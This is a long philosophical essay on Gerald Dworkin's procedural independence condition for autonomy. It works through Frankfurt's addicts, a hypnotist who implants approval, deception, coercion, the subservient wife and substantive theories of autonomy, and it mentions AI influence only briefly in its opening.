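# Dworkin's Procedural Independence Condition and AI Influence on Reflective Endorsement

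## What is reflective endorsement, and why is it not enough for autonomy?

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life, acting on one's own desires and values rather than ones imposed by others. Much modern philosophical work on it starts from reflective endorsement, a person's approval of her own desires after thinking about them. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought that such approval mattered but that a manipulator could produce it. He therefore added a second requirement, which he called procedural independence. The approval must not result from hypnosis, deception or similar interference. Dworkin had human manipulators in mind, but the requirement applies equally to AI systems that people consult about what to aim for and what sort of person to be.

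### Desires about desires

Ruth, an accountant, wants to learn the cello. This is a first-order desire because it is a desire to do something. She is also glad that she wants to learn the cello, and would be sorry if the desire faded. Her gladness is a second-order attitude because it is about one of her own desires. Second-order attitudes can also be hostile. If Ruth had decided that only envy of her musical sister drew her to the cello, she might have wanted the lessons just as much but wished that she didn't.

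Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave this distinction its standard form and added that wanting to have a desire is not always wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. Other people want a particular desire to be their will, meaning the desire that moves them to act, and Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Ruth has one when she wants both to practise and to lie on the sofa, and wants the desire to practise to be the one that moves her. In siding with that desire, she "identifies" with it, as Frankfurt and Dworkin both call taking a desire as one's own.

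Whether a desire is Ruth's own is a different matter from whether she is free to act on it. If her neighbours obtain a court order against the cello, she loses some freedom of action, but her wish to play remains as much hers as it was. Frankfurt describes a purer case, in which someone has lost the freedom to act without knowing it and goes on forming desires as freely as before. A person can also be free to act on a desire that is not her own. As John Christman observed in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), someone acting on a preference placed in her by hypnosis meets no restraint. Christman suggested that freedom in the full sense needs both an absence of restraints and a desire that the person formed autonomously.

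Philosophers also disagree about what autonomy is a property of. Dworkin applied the term to a person's whole way of living, which one can judge only over long stretches of a life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Christman also allows a narrower use, on which a smoker can be autonomous in general but not with respect to smoking. The puzzle about Ruth involves the narrower use, because it concerns one desire and her approval of it.

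### Frankfurt's three addicts

Addiction is a problem for the old and attractive view that people are free when they do what they want, because an addict who takes his drug is, in a plain sense, doing what he wants. Dworkin and Frankfurt independently proposed similar solutions. In "Acting Freely" (1970), Dworkin proposed that people act freely when they act for reasons they do not mind acting from. Frankfurt's paper followed a year later. Both explained freedom in terms of the relation between a person's first-order desires and her attitudes towards them, so philosophers call this kind of theory hierarchical. Frankfurt was writing about free will and paid little attention to the word "autonomy", but later writers treated the two proposals as a single model of autonomy.

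Frankfurt built his case on two addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should be the one that moves him. By taking that side, he makes that desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other. He can then meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his, even though the craving is literally his desire. The other addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. He is a "wanton", Frankfurt's word for a creature with desires but no second-order volitions. A wanton may reason skilfully about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who is moved by the desire for it.

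The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to weaken. In Frankfurt's view, his will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but he still takes the drug freely and of his own free will. This is because his desire for the drug is effective for two reasons: he is physiologically addicted, and he wants that desire to be effective. By wanting this, Frankfurt writes, he "has made this will his own".

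So two men can have the same chemistry, craving and behaviour, and differ only in what they think of the craving. On Frankfurt's view, that difference is enough to make the motive one man's own and a foreign force in the other. The idea also has practical appeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* connects it with paternalism. A decision that comes from a person's considered values seems to deserve protection from interference, even when others would have chosen differently, and a lapse that she herself deplores seems to deserve less. Nobody has to draw up a list of respectable desires to apply the theory. Frankfurt also sets no restriction on the grounds of approval, so a person may form her second-order volitions capriciously, without any moral reflection.

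### Acknowledging a desire and approving of it

The word "identification" is central to this theory, but it can mean either accepting a motive as one's own or wanting to have it. Dworkin's description, which Samantha Vice quotes in *Personal Autonomy* (1999), has elements of both in saying that a person may assimilate the influences that motivate her to herself, and see herself as "the kind of person who wishes to be moved in particular ways". She can assimilate a motive with indifference, but wishing to be moved by it involves some approval.

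If identifying with a desire means only acknowledging it as one's own, the requirement is too easy to meet. Christman points out that people can accurately acknowledge desires that they did nothing to form and would never have chosen. An addict may admit that the craving is part of him, and a woman whose parents drilled an ambition into her may admit that the ambition is now hers. If admission were enough, imposed desires would count as autonomous whenever people admitted to having them.

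Suppose instead that identification means approval. Imposed desires that a person deplores then no longer count as her own, but neither do many desires that nobody imposed. Ruth, for example, likes to outplay her sister, though she has thought this petty for thirty years. The desire is still hers, and she would be right to apologise for it. Christman objected that on this reading a person could be autonomous only if she were perfect in her own eyes.

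Vice looks for a position between the two. Following the philosopher Bernard Berofsky, she distinguishes endorsing a motive from appropriating it, which means including it in one's sense of who one is, perhaps with regret. She notes that people who don't approve of a motive need not be alienated from it. This seems psychologically right, and it allows Ruth's pettiness to count as her own. But people can also come to accept imposed desires with regret, so appropriation does not rule those desires out, and Vice makes her proposal subject to Dworkin's second condition. The theory is better tested on the reading that requires approval, which is more demanding, because a manipulator who can get someone to approve of a motive can also get them to acknowledge it.

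### The hypnotist

In a variant of Ruth's case, she has no interest in music on Monday. That night a hypnotist, without her knowledge, implants a wish to learn the cello. She wakes up with the wish, finds it absurd in someone with no free evenings, and wants to be rid of it. The hierarchical theory handles this case well. Ruth is like the unwilling addict, and the wish is not her own in the sense that matters. The theory need not condemn hypnosis as such, however. If Ruth had been learning the cello for years and had hired the hypnotist to strengthen her resolve to practise, she would already have approved of having the stronger desire.

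A more thorough hypnotist could implant both the wish to learn the cello and a settled gladness at having that wish. When Ruth reflects, she finds that she wants to play and is pleased to want it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Problem of Manipulation. Comparing Ruth with Joan shows why it is hard for the theory. Joan's interest grew over ten years of going to concerts, playing a borrowed instrument, and arguing with herself at length about the money.

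1. The hierarchical theory judges a desire by the person's present attitudes and the relations among them: whether she has the desire, whether she approves of it, and whether it moves her as she wants it to.
2. Ruth and Joan are alike in all these respects. Each wants to play, approves of wanting to, and practises out of a desire by which she wants to be moved.
3. The theory must therefore give the same verdict on both. If Joan's desire is autonomous, so is Ruth's.
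4. But the hypnotist decided what Ruth would want and what she would think of wanting it. Nobody did this to Joan.

The two women differ in how they came to approve of their desires, but on a purely structural theory, only their present desires and attitudes matter. Ruth cannot discover by introspection where her approval came from. Nor could an observer who knew all her desires and her attitudes towards them, because the pattern is the same as Joan's. Ruth might remember the session, or the hypnotist might confess, but that would only be evidence about the origin of her approval, which makes no difference on such a theory.

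Requiring Ruth to approve of her approval as well does not help, because the hypnotist can implant that too. A separate objection is that demanding a further endorsement behind every endorsement threatens never to end. In 1987 Frankfurt proposed that an identification settles the matter when a person makes it decisively, without reservation and in the belief that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Christman answered with a hypnotist who also instructs the person to go on identifying with the desire even after learning of the hypnosis. Other theories of the same family ask whether a motive fits a person's long-term plans, her judgements of what is worth doing, or the things she stably cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a strict theory of this kind treats the origin of the higher-order attitudes as irrelevant. A hypnotist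 could meet these tests by implanting the plans and cares too, or by picking a desire that suits those Ruth already has.

One response is to accept the result, and Frankfurt comes close to doing so. He finds it coherent that another agent could be responsible for a person's having a free will. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both men may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, much as two people who each flick a switch for the same lamp are each fully responsible for the light. This case is milder than Ruth's, since the other man produces only the addiction and not the addict's delight in it, but Frankfurt's remark about free will is not limited to such cases.

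A good reason for this position is that everyone's attitudes have outside causes. Joan's parents, whom she did not choose, played Bach at breakfast. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify an approval, nobody would approve of anything autonomously. The objection to Ruth's hypnotist must therefore be that he is the wrong kind of cause, and anyone who makes this objection needs to explain why he is.

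Still, Frankfurt's point about responsibility does not settle the question of autonomy. Ruth may well be to blame for playing scales at midnight, but it does not follow that she is governing herself in taking up the cello. According to Christman, either people like Ruth lack autonomy despite their decisive approval, in which case approval is not sufficient, or they have it, in which case the theory implies that obviously manipulated people are autonomous. Most readers will find the first option much easier to believe, and it leaves open that approval is part of what autonomy requires.

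No real hypnotist is this skilled, but the same pattern can occur without hypnosis. Christman discusses a woman whose whole upbringing has taught her to see a subservient life as her true calling. She wants that life and, on reflection, approves of wanting it. Her case is more disputable than Ruth's because everyone has an upbringing, and it would be rash to assume that every strict childhood works like hypnosis. Her case still shows that a person's judgements about her own desires can come from the same source as the desires.

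Dworkin responded by keeping identification and adding a condition on how it came about. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) therefore classes his theory as procedural and Frankfurt's as structural. In the *Epilogue* to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin contrasted people influenced by hypnotic suggestion or deception with people influenced by true information and rational inquiry. He wrote that we think someone else is responsible for the first group's reasoning and conclusions. On this view, Ruth's approval of her new desire fails the condition because of what happened on Monday night.

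## What exactly does procedural independence require?

Dworkin developed the condition in the article "Autonomy and Behavior Control" (1976), the essay "The Concept of Autonomy" (1981) and the book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He gave examples of the influences it excludes and a general standard for recognising them, but no complete list. In 1988 he changed his mind about what the condition protects.

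### The dispute over behaviour control

The 1976 article appeared in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, when psychologists and doctors were promoting new ways of changing how people behave. Dworkin named operant conditioning (shaping behaviour through rewards and punishments), psychotropic drugs, electrical brain stimulation and psychosurgery. Some theorists also held that a science of behaviour could do without notions such as free will, dignity and autonomy. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had become the best-known of them with *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). Noam Chomsky, in a review on chomsky.info (1971), asked what objection to tight social control would be left if freedom and dignity were merely outdated beliefs.

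Dworkin saw that the theoretical and practical disputes were linked. Whether a drug and an argument affect autonomy differently matters little unless autonomy is possible and worth having. If it is, techniques may affect it in distinctive ways and to different degrees, and those differences could help us decide which techniques to permit. He therefore needed a concept of autonomy that could distinguish between techniques. He could not count every deliberate change in someone's behaviour as a violation of autonomy, because teaching is such a change. He also could not treat the subject's contentment as enough to show that autonomy was intact, because a skilful enough operation on the brain would produce it.

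Kant's concept of autonomy did not suit this purpose. Dworkin read Kant as saying that autonomy means giving oneself moral principles that do not depend on upbringing, biology or inclination. But someone who worries about how a drug affects a patient is not mainly worried about the patient's moral principles. Iosa (2017) reports in *Autonomía personal y reflexión* that Dworkin took the worry to be about how a person's behaviour is related to everything that motivates her, including beliefs, emotions, habits and compulsions.

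### "His" and "his own"

Dworkin also thought it made no sense to say that people choose their motives from scratch. People grow up slowly, with a given biology, among parents, siblings and friends, in a culture that existed before them, so they already have many desires by the time they can ask what they want. But a person who cannot adopt his motives from nothing, Dworkin wrote, "can still judge them after the fact". This is why he located autonomy in second-order attitudes, which are attitudes people take toward their own motives.

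Dworkin's example is a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking even though he knows cigarettes harm him. He might prefer an arrangement that makes the taste and smell of tobacco nauseate him. His avoidance of cigarettes would not be under his voluntary control, yet Dworkin counted the nausea as the smoker's own influence, because it moves him in a way he wants to be moved. Much the same sort of behaviour control alarmed people in 1976, but on Dworkin's view it can express a person's autonomy.

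However, Iosa points out that the word "judge" could mean either evaluating a desire and concluding that it is worth having, or simply having a favourable attitude to it. He argues that Dworkin's theory fails either way. If second-order attitudes are conclusions of reflection, it should matter only whether the reflection was free, not whether it ended in approval. If they are just psychological facts with causes like any other, Iosa sees no sense in singling out some of the causes as undue interference.

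The first half of this argument is too quick. People don't reason their way to a taste for olives, but we can still object to a neurosurgeon installing it overnight, which is obviously different from acquiring it by eating olives. The second half is stronger, and Dworkin moved somewhat closer to it when he later changed his view.

Dworkin wrote in 1976 that the autonomous person does "his own thing", and he split the phrase into two conditions to account for approval that a manipulator has produced. A motive is *his* if he identifies with it, which Dworkin called authenticity. It is *his own* only if he also came to identify with it independently. Ruth's wish to learn the cello is hers but not her own, because the hypnotist implanted both the wish and her approval of it.

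In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) combined the two requirements in what he called the full formula for autonomy. On this formula, a person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires, goals and values, and nothing has influenced this identification in ways that "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual". "Alien" describes the process of identification, so the desire itself may have any origin. Suppose that the hypnotist implants only the wish to play. If Ruth finds out, thinks about it for several months, talks to friends who have no stake in the matter, and decides that she is glad of the wish, she satisfies the formula.

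Vice defends this result by arguing that if a forced origin permanently disqualified a desire, people could never make their upbringing their own, and some plainly do. She also argues that procedural independence should be read as a limit on how identification may come about, because no one could meet a demand that every motive originate in the person who has it.

### The influences Dworkin named

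In 1976 Dworkin observed that a person's identification with his motives might be the product of manipulation, deception or the withholding of relevant information, "and so on". Others may then have influenced him so decisively that we are unwilling to see the result as his own choice. Dworkin's named examples do not include threats. He also concluded from his theory that anyone who values autonomy should not use methods that interfere with a person's ability to reflect on her first-order motives.

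Dworkin's full formula of 1981 replaces the 1976 list with a general contrast, repeated in his 1988 book, between influences that "subvert" people's reflective and critical faculties and influences that "promote and improve" them. He added in the book that the line must not be ad hoc. Whether anyone can draw it clearly enough to use is a separate problem. Iosa reports that Dworkin counted education, information, role models, argument and the demand that people think logically among the influences that respect independence. Iosa's list of paradigm cases that violate it is longer than the 1976 list. It includes manipulation and deception, and adds hypnosis, subliminal influence and "coercive persuasion", which means changing someone's convictions under prolonged pressure, as captors have tried to do with prisoners. Iosa puts a question mark beside propaganda.

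Manipulation and deception therefore clearly violate procedural independence, but it is less certain whether withholding information and coercion do. In his later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, Dworkin lists lying, threats of bodily compulsion, and withholding information that a person has a right to have as clear interferences with someone's "liberty or autonomy". The "or" makes this list hard to use as evidence about procedural independence, since a threat might be included only because it reduces liberty.

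The 1976 examples also differ from the general standard. Manipulating, deceiving and withholding information are things one person does to another, but a person's faculties can also fail without anyone's interference, through exhaustion or a narrow education. Dworkin remarked in 1976 that a person may approve of his motives because he is unable to see his situation critically. Iosa gives the example of a woman from a fiercely sexist community who comes to want eighteen children and sole responsibility for raising them. Perhaps nobody lied to her or manipulated her, and the people who raised her may have believed everything they taught. She passes if the condition rules out only the kinds of interference in the examples, but she may well fail the general standard, depending on whether her education left her able to question what she was taught. Dworkin's wording supports either reading, and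 the choice between them affects far more people than hypnosis does.

### How deception, manipulation and threats can produce approval

These influences violate the condition only if they affect what a person thinks of her desire, not just what she does. If a music shop lies to Ruth about the price of a cello, she may buy the wrong instrument, but she still has the same reasons for being glad that she wants to play.

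Suppose instead that Ruth's aunt tells her, falsely, that Ruth's grandmother was a cellist who gave up playing to raise a family. Ruth had been only mildly curious about the cello. Now she is proud of her interest because she thinks she is recovering something the family lost. Her reasoning is good, but her aunt chose the premise for her. The lie controls what Ruth has to reflect on without damaging her ability to reflect, so Dworkin's 1976 rule covers deception only if "interfere" is read broadly enough to include this kind of control.

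Silence can have the same effect. Ruth's teacher notices early signs that her left hand will not stand years of practice, but says nothing because he wants the fees. Ruth approves of her new passion largely because she expects to keep it into old age. James Stacey Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions, which counts against treating such cases as failures of autonomy. He seems right about ignorance alone. If the teacher had missed the signs too, Ruth would know just as little, but nobody would be steering her. Dworkin's example still holds if the problem is the teacher's control over her conclusion rather than the gap in her knowledge.

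People leave things out all the time, so anyone who uses this defence has to explain which omissions amount to control. That seems to require a view of what the teacher owed her, and Dworkin's phrase about information a person has "a right to have" suggests the same. Yet in the same encyclopedia entry he recommends trying to define a concept without moral terms before accepting a definition that uses them.

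Manipulation doesn't require lying or withholding information. Suppose a friend who wants a duet partner is warm to Ruth when she talks about music and distant when she doesn't. After a year, Ruth feels ashamed in the weeks when she doesn't want to play. The friend has changed the feelings by which Ruth approves or disapproves of her desires, without giving her a reason to feel differently. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but most would probably call this manipulation.

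Coercion is harder to explain as a failure of procedural independence. A robber who threatens to shoot changes what his victim does, but usually not how the victim judges his own motive. The victim hands over his wallet and resents being moved by fear. He acts unfreely, but he has not identified with his motive, so there is no identification to assess for procedural independence.

When Christman groups many threats with brainwashing and manipulation as violations of autonomy, he is discussing a right to control a certain area of one's own life. People can violate that right without affecting anyone's capacity to reflect. In his example, parents keep secretly buying their adolescent daughter's clothes, and even her car, before she can choose them herself. They treat her as though she could not form her own tastes, although she can.

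Threats can still produce approval if they last long enough. Suppose Ruth's husband threatens to leave each time she goes to a music lesson, so she stops going. Over several years she stops wanting to play, and eventually she sees music as a selfish hobby and is relieved to have lost interest. The threats have changed her judgement of her desire to play as well as her behaviour, and Dworkin's condition should exclude the resulting approval.

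Christman takes from the philosopher Jon Elster a distinction between sour grapes, which means ceasing to want something because one cannot get it, and deliberately shaping one's character to fit limited possibilities. If Ruth had instead recognized that her husband would not relent, and had set out to care more about gardening, she would have worked out her new attitude for herself in response to coercion. Christman regards such planning as compatible with autonomy. So whether coercion that changes someone's approval undermines their autonomy depends on how it changes that approval.

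### Choosing to obey

The questions so far all concern how a person's approval arises. Dworkin deliberately left out what the person approves of. In 1976 he considered someone who wants to do whatever his mother or his government tells him to do, and who came to want this without improper influence. This person has procedural independence but has given up *substantive* independence, meaning that he no longer makes his own decisions or relies on his own judgement.

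Agnes, a forty-year-old surveyor, is considering joining an enclosed religious order. She spends two years visiting and reads memoirs by women who left in anger. The abbess tells her exactly how little she will decide for herself, and nobody hurries her. She then takes a vow of obedience, after which the abbess chooses her work, reading and company. Agnes is glad to want this life. Her approval rests on accurate information and long reflection, so she easily passes the procedural test, but she fails the substantive one because the abbess makes her daily decisions.

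Dworkin admitted that people like Agnes give up something we are inclined to consider an important part of autonomy. But he refused to require substantive independence, because every version he could find that was strict enough to exclude the servile lackey and the conformist also excluded compassionate, loyal and moral people, whose actions depend partly on what others need. Requiring it also seemed to make commitment to a lover, a cause or a group count against autonomy. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* quotes his conclusion that a conception insisting on substantive independence has no "claim to our respect as an ideal".

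The dilemma is weaker than Dworkin thought. A compassionate neighbour responds to the needs of others, but she generally works out for herself what those needs are and how to meet them, whereas the lackey leaves that to his master. One could therefore require people to use their own judgement without requiring them to ignore everyone else. But this would still exclude Agnes and some loyalty, since people who trust each other sometimes act on the other's judgement instead of their own.

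Dworkin's account is content-neutral. It allows any desire or value to be autonomous if the person came to approve of it in the right way. He had broader reasons for this neutrality. He thought that human goods are irreducibly various and that usually no overarching principle ranks one plan of life above another. He also thought that people with very different outlooks must be able to share a fundamental moral concept, and that they would not agree on one that prescribed how to live. He wrote in 1988 that an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner". He expected people who reflect critically on their values to be suspicious of authority and custom, but he did not make this part of the definition of autonomy.

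Under the full formula, the slave in that list is autonomous if he approves of his condition and nobody engineered his approval, even though he is not free and could not leave if he changed his mind. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana among those who also require substantive independence. They argue that a person living under severe constraint does not govern herself, even if she entered into it freely. The usual reply is that "autonomous" would then apply only to ways of life the theorist approves of. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen considers the contrast between content-neutral and substantive theories confused. He thinks the real question, at least in liberal societies, is whether reasonable people could accept the values that a theory of autonomy implies.

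Whoever is right, Dworkin's theory is content-neutral, so it cannot object to a life of obedience just because it is obedient. If something has gone wrong with a contented subordinate, the fault must lie in how she came to be content, and procedural independence is the only test his theory has for finding it.

### From identification to a capacity

In the 1988 book, Dworkin dropped the requirement that a person identify with her motives. He required instead the "capacity to raise the question" of whether to identify with them or reject them. Salloch (2024), in *Ecological preferences and patient autonomy*, presents this as an addition to his earlier view. Vice treats it as a replacement, and she is right that it removes a requirement. Someone who deplored what moved her was not autonomous on the old view, but she may be on the new one, as long as she can ask herself whether she deplores it.

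Dworkin's stated reason came from the cases that had motivated the condition. He argued that brainwashing and manipulation damage a person's ability to make or reject identifications, rather than the identifications themselves. Vice suspects that he was also influenced by how easily identifications change. A person may embrace a desire in May and reject it in June, but Dworkin wanted autonomy to describe a whole way of living. Vice replies that people do not re-examine their motives each time they act. Many of their identifications are settled and last for years, so actual identification can be a feature of a life as well as of a moment.

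Vice has three main objections to the change. The first is that people could count as autonomous without ever using the capacity. Her example is Isabel Archer, the intelligent and self-aware heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, whom another character's scheming prevents from directing her own life. Vice thinks it absurd to call Isabel autonomous just because she has every mental resource Dworkin requires. The objection is weaker than it looks, because elsewhere in his book Dworkin describes being autonomous as having "a certain capacity" and exercising it.

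Requiring people to use the capacity does not answer her next objection, which is about alienation. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has the capacity and uses it whenever he deplores his craving, but he clearly does not govern himself. Dworkin could cite a fuller definition from the same book, which adds an ability "either to identify with" one's desires "or to change them". The addict can do neither, so he does not meet this definition. But the definition brings back much of what the new view was supposed to remove, because a person's actual desires and attitudes matter again.

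Vice also notes that the capacity definition omits procedural independence. She cites the philosopher Alfred Mele, who observed that autonomy then seems to be a "wholly internal matter", because a person can have the relevant abilities whatever their history. In 1981 the procedural independence condition applied to the history of a particular approval. If autonomy is a capacity, the condition would naturally protect that capacity, and an influence would violate the condition only by damaging the capacity.

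The two versions can give different results in Ruth's case. On the full formula, her approval fails the condition because the hypnotist produced it. On the capacity version, the result depends on whether he left her able to reject the desire. If he made her unable to feel anything but glad about it, the condition still excludes his influence. If he implanted the gladness but left her able to think again, she can reconsider the desire on Tuesday morning and still approve of it because of the gladness he implanted. Her capacity is then intact, and it is hard to see how the condition could exclude his influence.

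Deception is even harder to exclude. The aunt's deception left Ruth's faculties intact, and Ruth would change her mind if she learned the truth about her grandmother. Yet in the epilogue to his 1988 book, Dworkin treated deception as a standard violation, on the ground that someone else is responsible for the conclusions. That objection makes sense only if the history of particular approvals matters as well as the health of the capacity that produced them.

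The two versions can be combined by saying that an autonomous life requires a working capacity for reflection, and that any given approval within that life must also have come about independently. Vice reports that most writers treat the full formula as Dworkin's core account. The full formula is also more useful for judging whether a particular approval is a person's own, because a person with excellent powers of reflection can still have been deceived about the cello.

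## Is the line between subverting and improving reflection clear enough to use?

To apply Dworkin's full formula to Ruth's gladness about the cello, someone has to decide whether the influences behind it subverted or improved her reflective faculties. Dworkin gives examples of each but no general rule for cases unlike them. Without a rule, it is hard to see what would stop people from calling an influence subversive because they disapprove of it, which is the ad hoc line-drawing he wanted to avoid.

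To subvert a faculty is to make it work worse, so people who disagree about what good judgement is can agree on every fact about an influence and still disagree about whether it subverted anyone's judgement. This is more troublesome than the vagueness of "bald", which is harmless because people who disagree about a borderline case still agree that they are counting hairs. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, states the general problem. Everyone is subject to countless inner and outer forces, so a theory of autonomy has to explain when an influence reflects the person and when it does not.

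Dworkin's contrast also leaves out influences that neither subvert nor improve reflection. A brass band passes Ruth's window and puts her in a good mood, which leads her to approve of her new hobby. The band has not damaged or improved her ability to reflect. It seems best to read the condition as forbidding only subversion, since nobody could avoid every neutral influence.

### Four ordinary influences

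Schooling is hard to classify, even though Dworkin counted education among the influences that respect independence. A pupil may have one history teacher who makes her compare two accounts of the same battle, which plainly improves her critical faculties, and another who drills the class in one patriotic account and marks down anyone who questions it. She may then leave school better at weighing evidence and worse at imagining that her country could be in the wrong. Dworkin did not explain how to combine these effects. Small children raise another difficulty, since they don't yet have the faculties that a lesson might subvert. A five-year-old learns that sharing is good long before she can ask whether it is, and she will later use that standard to judge her own desires.

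Advertising leaves people's critical faculties in place, but it is hard to say how it affects them. Suppose an advertisement shows a woman playing the cello alone beside a lake. Ruth comes to think of cellists as deep people, wants to be one, and is glad that she wants this. The advertisement contains no false statement, and Ruth could explain exactly how it works. That understanding may make little difference. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, describes a woman who chooses a crippling pair of stilettos although she understands the gender norms and economic forces behind the fashion, and may even market the shoes for a living. Her critical faculties seem excellent, but Walsh thinks role models and marketing may still have shaped her choice in ways her present reflection does not reveal.

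Dworkin's wording accommodates therapy better than a rule that only argument may change people's minds. Suppose Ruth envies her sister so much that she cannot think about music without losing her temper. A therapist has her talk about the envy every week until it weakens. Little of this is argument, but afterwards Ruth can consider calmly whether she wants to play at all. Dworkin's wording allows this because it concerns the effect on her faculties, whatever the means. Another therapist, who regards all ambition as a symptom, could use the same weekly conversations to make Ruth approve of wanting less. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether Ruth now sees her life more clearly or has merely lowered her expectations.

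Two families might raise their children in the same faith. One encourages dispute and expects a child to know the best objections to her beliefs. The other teaches that doubt is a sin, so a child who starts to question feels guilty and stops. Dworkin's wording distinguishes them quite well, because the second family penalises the child for using her critical faculties. But those parents would deny that they are subverting her reflection. They believe that pride corrupts human judgement and guilt protects it, so a child who distrusts her doubts will reason better than one who trusts them. Dworkin wanted a concept of autonomy that people with very different outlooks could share, and he could not refute these parents without taking a side on what counts as good reasoning about God.

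The line between subverting and improving reflection is fairly clear when an influence makes someone too angry, frightened or guilt-ridden to think. It is much less clear when an influence gives them the standards they think with, as much of any upbringing does.

### The subservient wife

This is why Christman's subservient wife, whose upbringing gave her both her wish to serve and her approval of it, is a difficult case. She need not be frightened, and she may judge everything else well. Christman thinks she is obviously manipulated, but Joan's parents passed on their love of Bach by much the same mixture of example and affection, and nobody would call Joan manipulated. One clear difference is that the wife's upbringing taught her to want something bad for her, but this is a judgement about what she learned, and Dworkin's theory is supposed to avoid such judgements.

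Thomas Hill's "deferential wife" is a better-known example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts that she buys the clothes her husband prefers, willingly moves to a new city for his career, and treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests or values of her own, and is glad and proud to serve him. Hill's description covers what she wants and how she feels about it, but not how she came to feel that way, which Dworkin's full formula also requires us to know. Knutzen is therefore too quick to list Dworkin's theory among those on which she counts as autonomous because she defers voluntarily. If she used to be a barrister and chose this life after years of thought, she passes, as Agnes did when she joined her religious order. If she had the childhood that Christman describes, the answer depends on whether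 it subverted her faculties.

In Marilyn Friedman's 1986 example, as Christman retells it, a woman hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it out of regard for a role that others have conditioned her to accept. A hierarchical theory treats her irritation much like the unwilling addict's craving, as a force that she disowns. Friedman suggests that the irritation may be more truly hers than the principles that condemn it.

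The example works well against the idea that a person's judgements about her desires have authority merely because they are higher-order, but it does not show that her impulses have that authority instead. A man whose parents taught him to despise foreigners might argue himself out of this and still flinch when a foreign family moves in next door. Like the woman's irritation, his flinch is a first-order impulse at odds with his principles, but in his case the upbringing produced the impulse. To decide which attitude is more his own, we have to ask where each came from, which is what procedural independence requires us to ask. Friedman's point is still useful as a source of evidence. If a woman must constantly force herself to live in a way she approves of, that is a good reason to examine how she came to approve of it. This evidence would be missing if her conditioning had succeeded completely,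 because she would no longer have to force herself.

### Influence without a manipulator

Examining the wife's past may not turn up anyone who manipulated her. Rodríguez Apólito (2020), in *Limiting Heteronomy*, argues that theorists have misled themselves by using manipulation and deception as their models of interference. Both usually involve one identifiable person deliberately acting on another. Gender oppression does not fit this model. A woman can leave a sexist partner and live better for it, but she still faces the pressures on women in general, and people who love her and mean well can pass those pressures on. The usual models also suggest an interruption to a life already under way, as when the hypnotist intervenes in Ruth's, whereas sexism and racism affect how people develop in the first place.

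Vice found a case of this kind in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. In Vice's view, the butler Stevens satisfies both of Dworkin's conditions but does not govern his own life. Social forms have shaped his character so thoroughly that he cannot, although nobody deceived him into becoming that sort of man.

Dworkin's 1976 examples suggest that his condition covers only what people do to one another. On that reading, the condition is fairly clear but misses socialisation, and Rodríguez Apólito's objection is decisive. The objection is weaker if customs can also subvert people's faculties. But the condition then applies to everything that formed the wife, including her language and her sense of humour, and Dworkin never supplied a standard for deciding which of these influences subverted her faculties.

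Rodríguez Apólito proposes revising our idea of independence, drawing on Michel Foucault's description of critique as "the art of not being governed quite so much". On her view, people need some independence before their reflection can count, but they also gain independence by reflecting. The subservient wife might start by learning how her idea of a good wife arose, and discover that what had seemed natural to her could have been otherwise. She would be thinking with a mind formed by her upbringing, as everyone does. This is a sensible account of how someone can become more independent, but it offers less help to an observer who wants to know whether the wife's present approval is independent enough. Rodríguez Apólito also restricts it to milder forms of oppression. Where oppression has crushed a person's sense of self or left her powerless to change her situation, she would judge the situation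 directly.

### Judging the life instead of the influence

Several philosophers take that direct approach more generally. Marina Oshana holds that a person who hands his choices over to someone else is not fully autonomous, even if his ability to choose remains intact. Natalie Stoljar looks at the norms behind a preference and denies that women act autonomously on preferences shaped by oppressive ideas of femininity. Paul Benson is more permissive about what autonomous people can choose but thinks they must have certain attitudes towards themselves, such as a sense of their own worth.

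Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, uses Adam and Eve to explain the difference between direct and indirect constraints on autonomy. A direct constraint might make them autonomous only if they don't eat the fruit of one tree. An indirect constraint allows them to eat it, provided they have the right capacities or attitudes when they choose.

Oshana's requirement settles the case of the subservient wife quickly. She fails it because of how she lives, whatever happened in her childhood. But Agnes fails it for the same reason, despite two years of careful thought. A requirement about how people live can also be too generous. Suppose the hypnotist makes a timid woman fiercely independent and proud of it. She now makes all her own decisions, so she meets the requirement, even though he decided what sort of person she would be. So a substantive requirement has to supplement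 a condition on the person's history rather than replace it.

The chapter *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, from a book on algorithmic systems, does combine the procedural and substantive requirements. In one example, Bari has little money and lives in an isolated community that expects her to care for her relatives and obey her husband. She has plenty of freedom in how she meets these expectations but little control over her life as a whole, whether the community enforces the expectations or she has come to share them. The substantive requirement is useful here because nobody has to trace what happened to Bari's critical faculties. But anyone who also keeps the procedural requirement still has to draw Dworkin's line in other cases.

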